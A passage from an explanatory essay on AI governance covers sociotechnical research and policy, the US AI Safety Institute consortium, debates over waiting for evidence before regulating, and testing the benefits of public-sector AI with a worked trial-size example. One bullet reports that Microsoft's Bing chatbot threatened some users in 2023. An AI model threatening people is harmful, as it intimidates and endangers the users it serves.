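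Social scientists saw early that governments might adopt one research community's view of beneficial AI. Just after Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer critical questions about AI's dangers. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. For the diagnostic tool, this would mean asking who runs the rural clinics as well as how accurate the tool is. Oduro and Kneese (2024) made the same case to US officials in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*.

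For a while, American officials seemed open to a broader view of AI safety. A federal advisory committee urged the US AI Safety Institute to treat safety as "an expansive field" that included broader societal concerns, according to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*. In September 2024 the institute's leaders heard from academics and campaigners, as described in the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024). By June 2025 a new administration had narrowed the institute's work and dropped "safety" from its name.

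*Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) examines what it takes for such research to affect policy. Researchers often hear that they should "translate" their findings into plain language for officials, and the study tests that advice against two cases.

One is the US institute's consortium, which brought together AI developers, users, academics and civil society. It had more than 200 members when it launched in February 2024, according to NIST, and later more than 290. NIST says they worked on five subjects, including model evaluations and "red-teaming", in which people try to make a system misbehave. The other is a network of more than 500 scholars, practitioners and government leaders. It matches officials with experts, responds to new policies and builds "trust-based relationships", according to Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative*.

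Oduro and colleagues conclude that, besides communicating more simply, researchers need relationships with policymakers and knowledge of official routes into government that many academics have never heard of. This is plausible, because an official with a week to draft a rule is more likely to call someone they know than search a journal. But three of the team's four members work at Data & Society, whose policy team works closely with the second network, so they had a reason to value what that network does. Two cases are also too few to show how often a relationship changes a decision.

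A system that relies on relationships and trust may also favour people who are already close to government, because a large company can pay staff to attend every meeting and a rural patients' group probably can't. These relationships are also fragile. NIST has since reoriented the consortium towards moving new technologies "from development to adoption" in close partnership with American industry, so members who had joined to study risks to society could keep their contacts but find that the consortium's work had changed.

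### Whether to wait for evidence

Even a well-connected researcher can only report what somebody has studied. Casper and colleagues argue that AI research is biased towards some questions, so policymakers who rely only on existing evidence will neglect certain harms. They give several reasons:

- **Companies choose what to disclose.** In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on why.
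- **Some effects are easier to measure.** Researchers can count a model's openly prejudiced statements more easily than they can detect subtle bias.
- **Disasters may give no warning.** The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded.
- **Researchers resemble each other.** Western studies of fairness concentrate on race and gender, and can miss divisions such as caste in India.
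- **Companies pay for much of the research.** They also employ many of the researchers, and have an interest in avoiding regulation.

In the Challenger example, if every launch had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would still be a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of nine successful launches in a row. Nine successes are therefore little evidence of whether the risk is one in ten or one in a thousand.

Casper and colleagues also infer from Birhane and colleagues' count of values that the field may produce evidence that highlights AI's benefits more than its harms. The count supports this only indirectly, because a researcher who never mentions justice in a paper on faster training might still report harm honestly when asked to look for it. The stronger version of the argument is that if few researchers study who loses from a system, officials will have little evidence that anyone does.

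The case for waiting to regulate is also serious. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI and said that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI mean little because there are no past cases to check them against. The investor Martin Casado first wants to know how much danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. A government that acts on a mistaken forecast could block useful products, strengthen large companies that can afford the paperwork, and find the rule hard to repeal.

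Casper and colleagues reply that industries have called for more evidence before as a way to delay action. They compare a recent letter opposing the Californian bill with old statements about tobacco and climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. The similarity is striking, but an argument that tobacco's defenders misused can still be right about something else. Their more concrete complaint is that a well-known article calling for "evidence-based AI policy" did not specify the ties that five of its seventeen authors had to AI companies.

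The paper proposes avoiding much of the dispute by first passing rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register advanced models, report accidents and protect whistleblowers. It lists 15 such aims and finds that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do more. These rules cost money, but much less than a ban would. Anyone who wants to wait for evidence has good reason to support them, because without them the evidence may never arrive.

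### Testing a benefit before buying the system

People who demand strong evidence of harm could demand it for benefits too. *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making*, a 2026 Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch, argues that too many leaders of US states accept claims of public benefit "at face value" and go straight to deciding how to use a system. It recommends that every agency follow a consistent process for deciding first whether to use AI at all. It offers several ways to set this up, because states differ in their laws and institutions.

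Many agencies already use AI, so the proposal comes late for them. By 2024, 59% of state and local government employees in one survey said their agency had made an AI application available. Agencies also use AI in decisions about food aid, health insurance and disability payments, where a mistake can leave someone without money for food.

In March 2024 the White House budget office set a similar rule for federal agencies, telling them to assess AI that could affect people's rights or safety before using it. Agencies had to state the expected benefit, if possible with a measure such as shorter waiting times. If they couldn't measure the benefit, they had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. The Trump administration replaced the policy in April 2025 but kept a requirement to state the expected benefit of "high-impact" systems. Under such rules, however, an agency assesses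 its own project, and may already have promised a minister or governor that the project will go ahead.

A trial would be better evidence than a form, but it has to be large enough to show whether some patients are worse off. Suppose the health service in the first section tested the diagnostic tool on 100 rural patients and compared them with 100 others receiving current care. The tool's true accuracy for rural patients is 72%, compared with 80% under current care. In groups that small, a gap of eight points or more would appear fairly often by chance even if the two methods were equally good, so an official could truthfully report "no significant difference". The service would need about 440 rural patients in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the loss by the usual statistical standard. It treats only 100 at a time, so it would have to run the trial for longer, share it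 with other regions, or have doctors and the tool diagnose the same patients.
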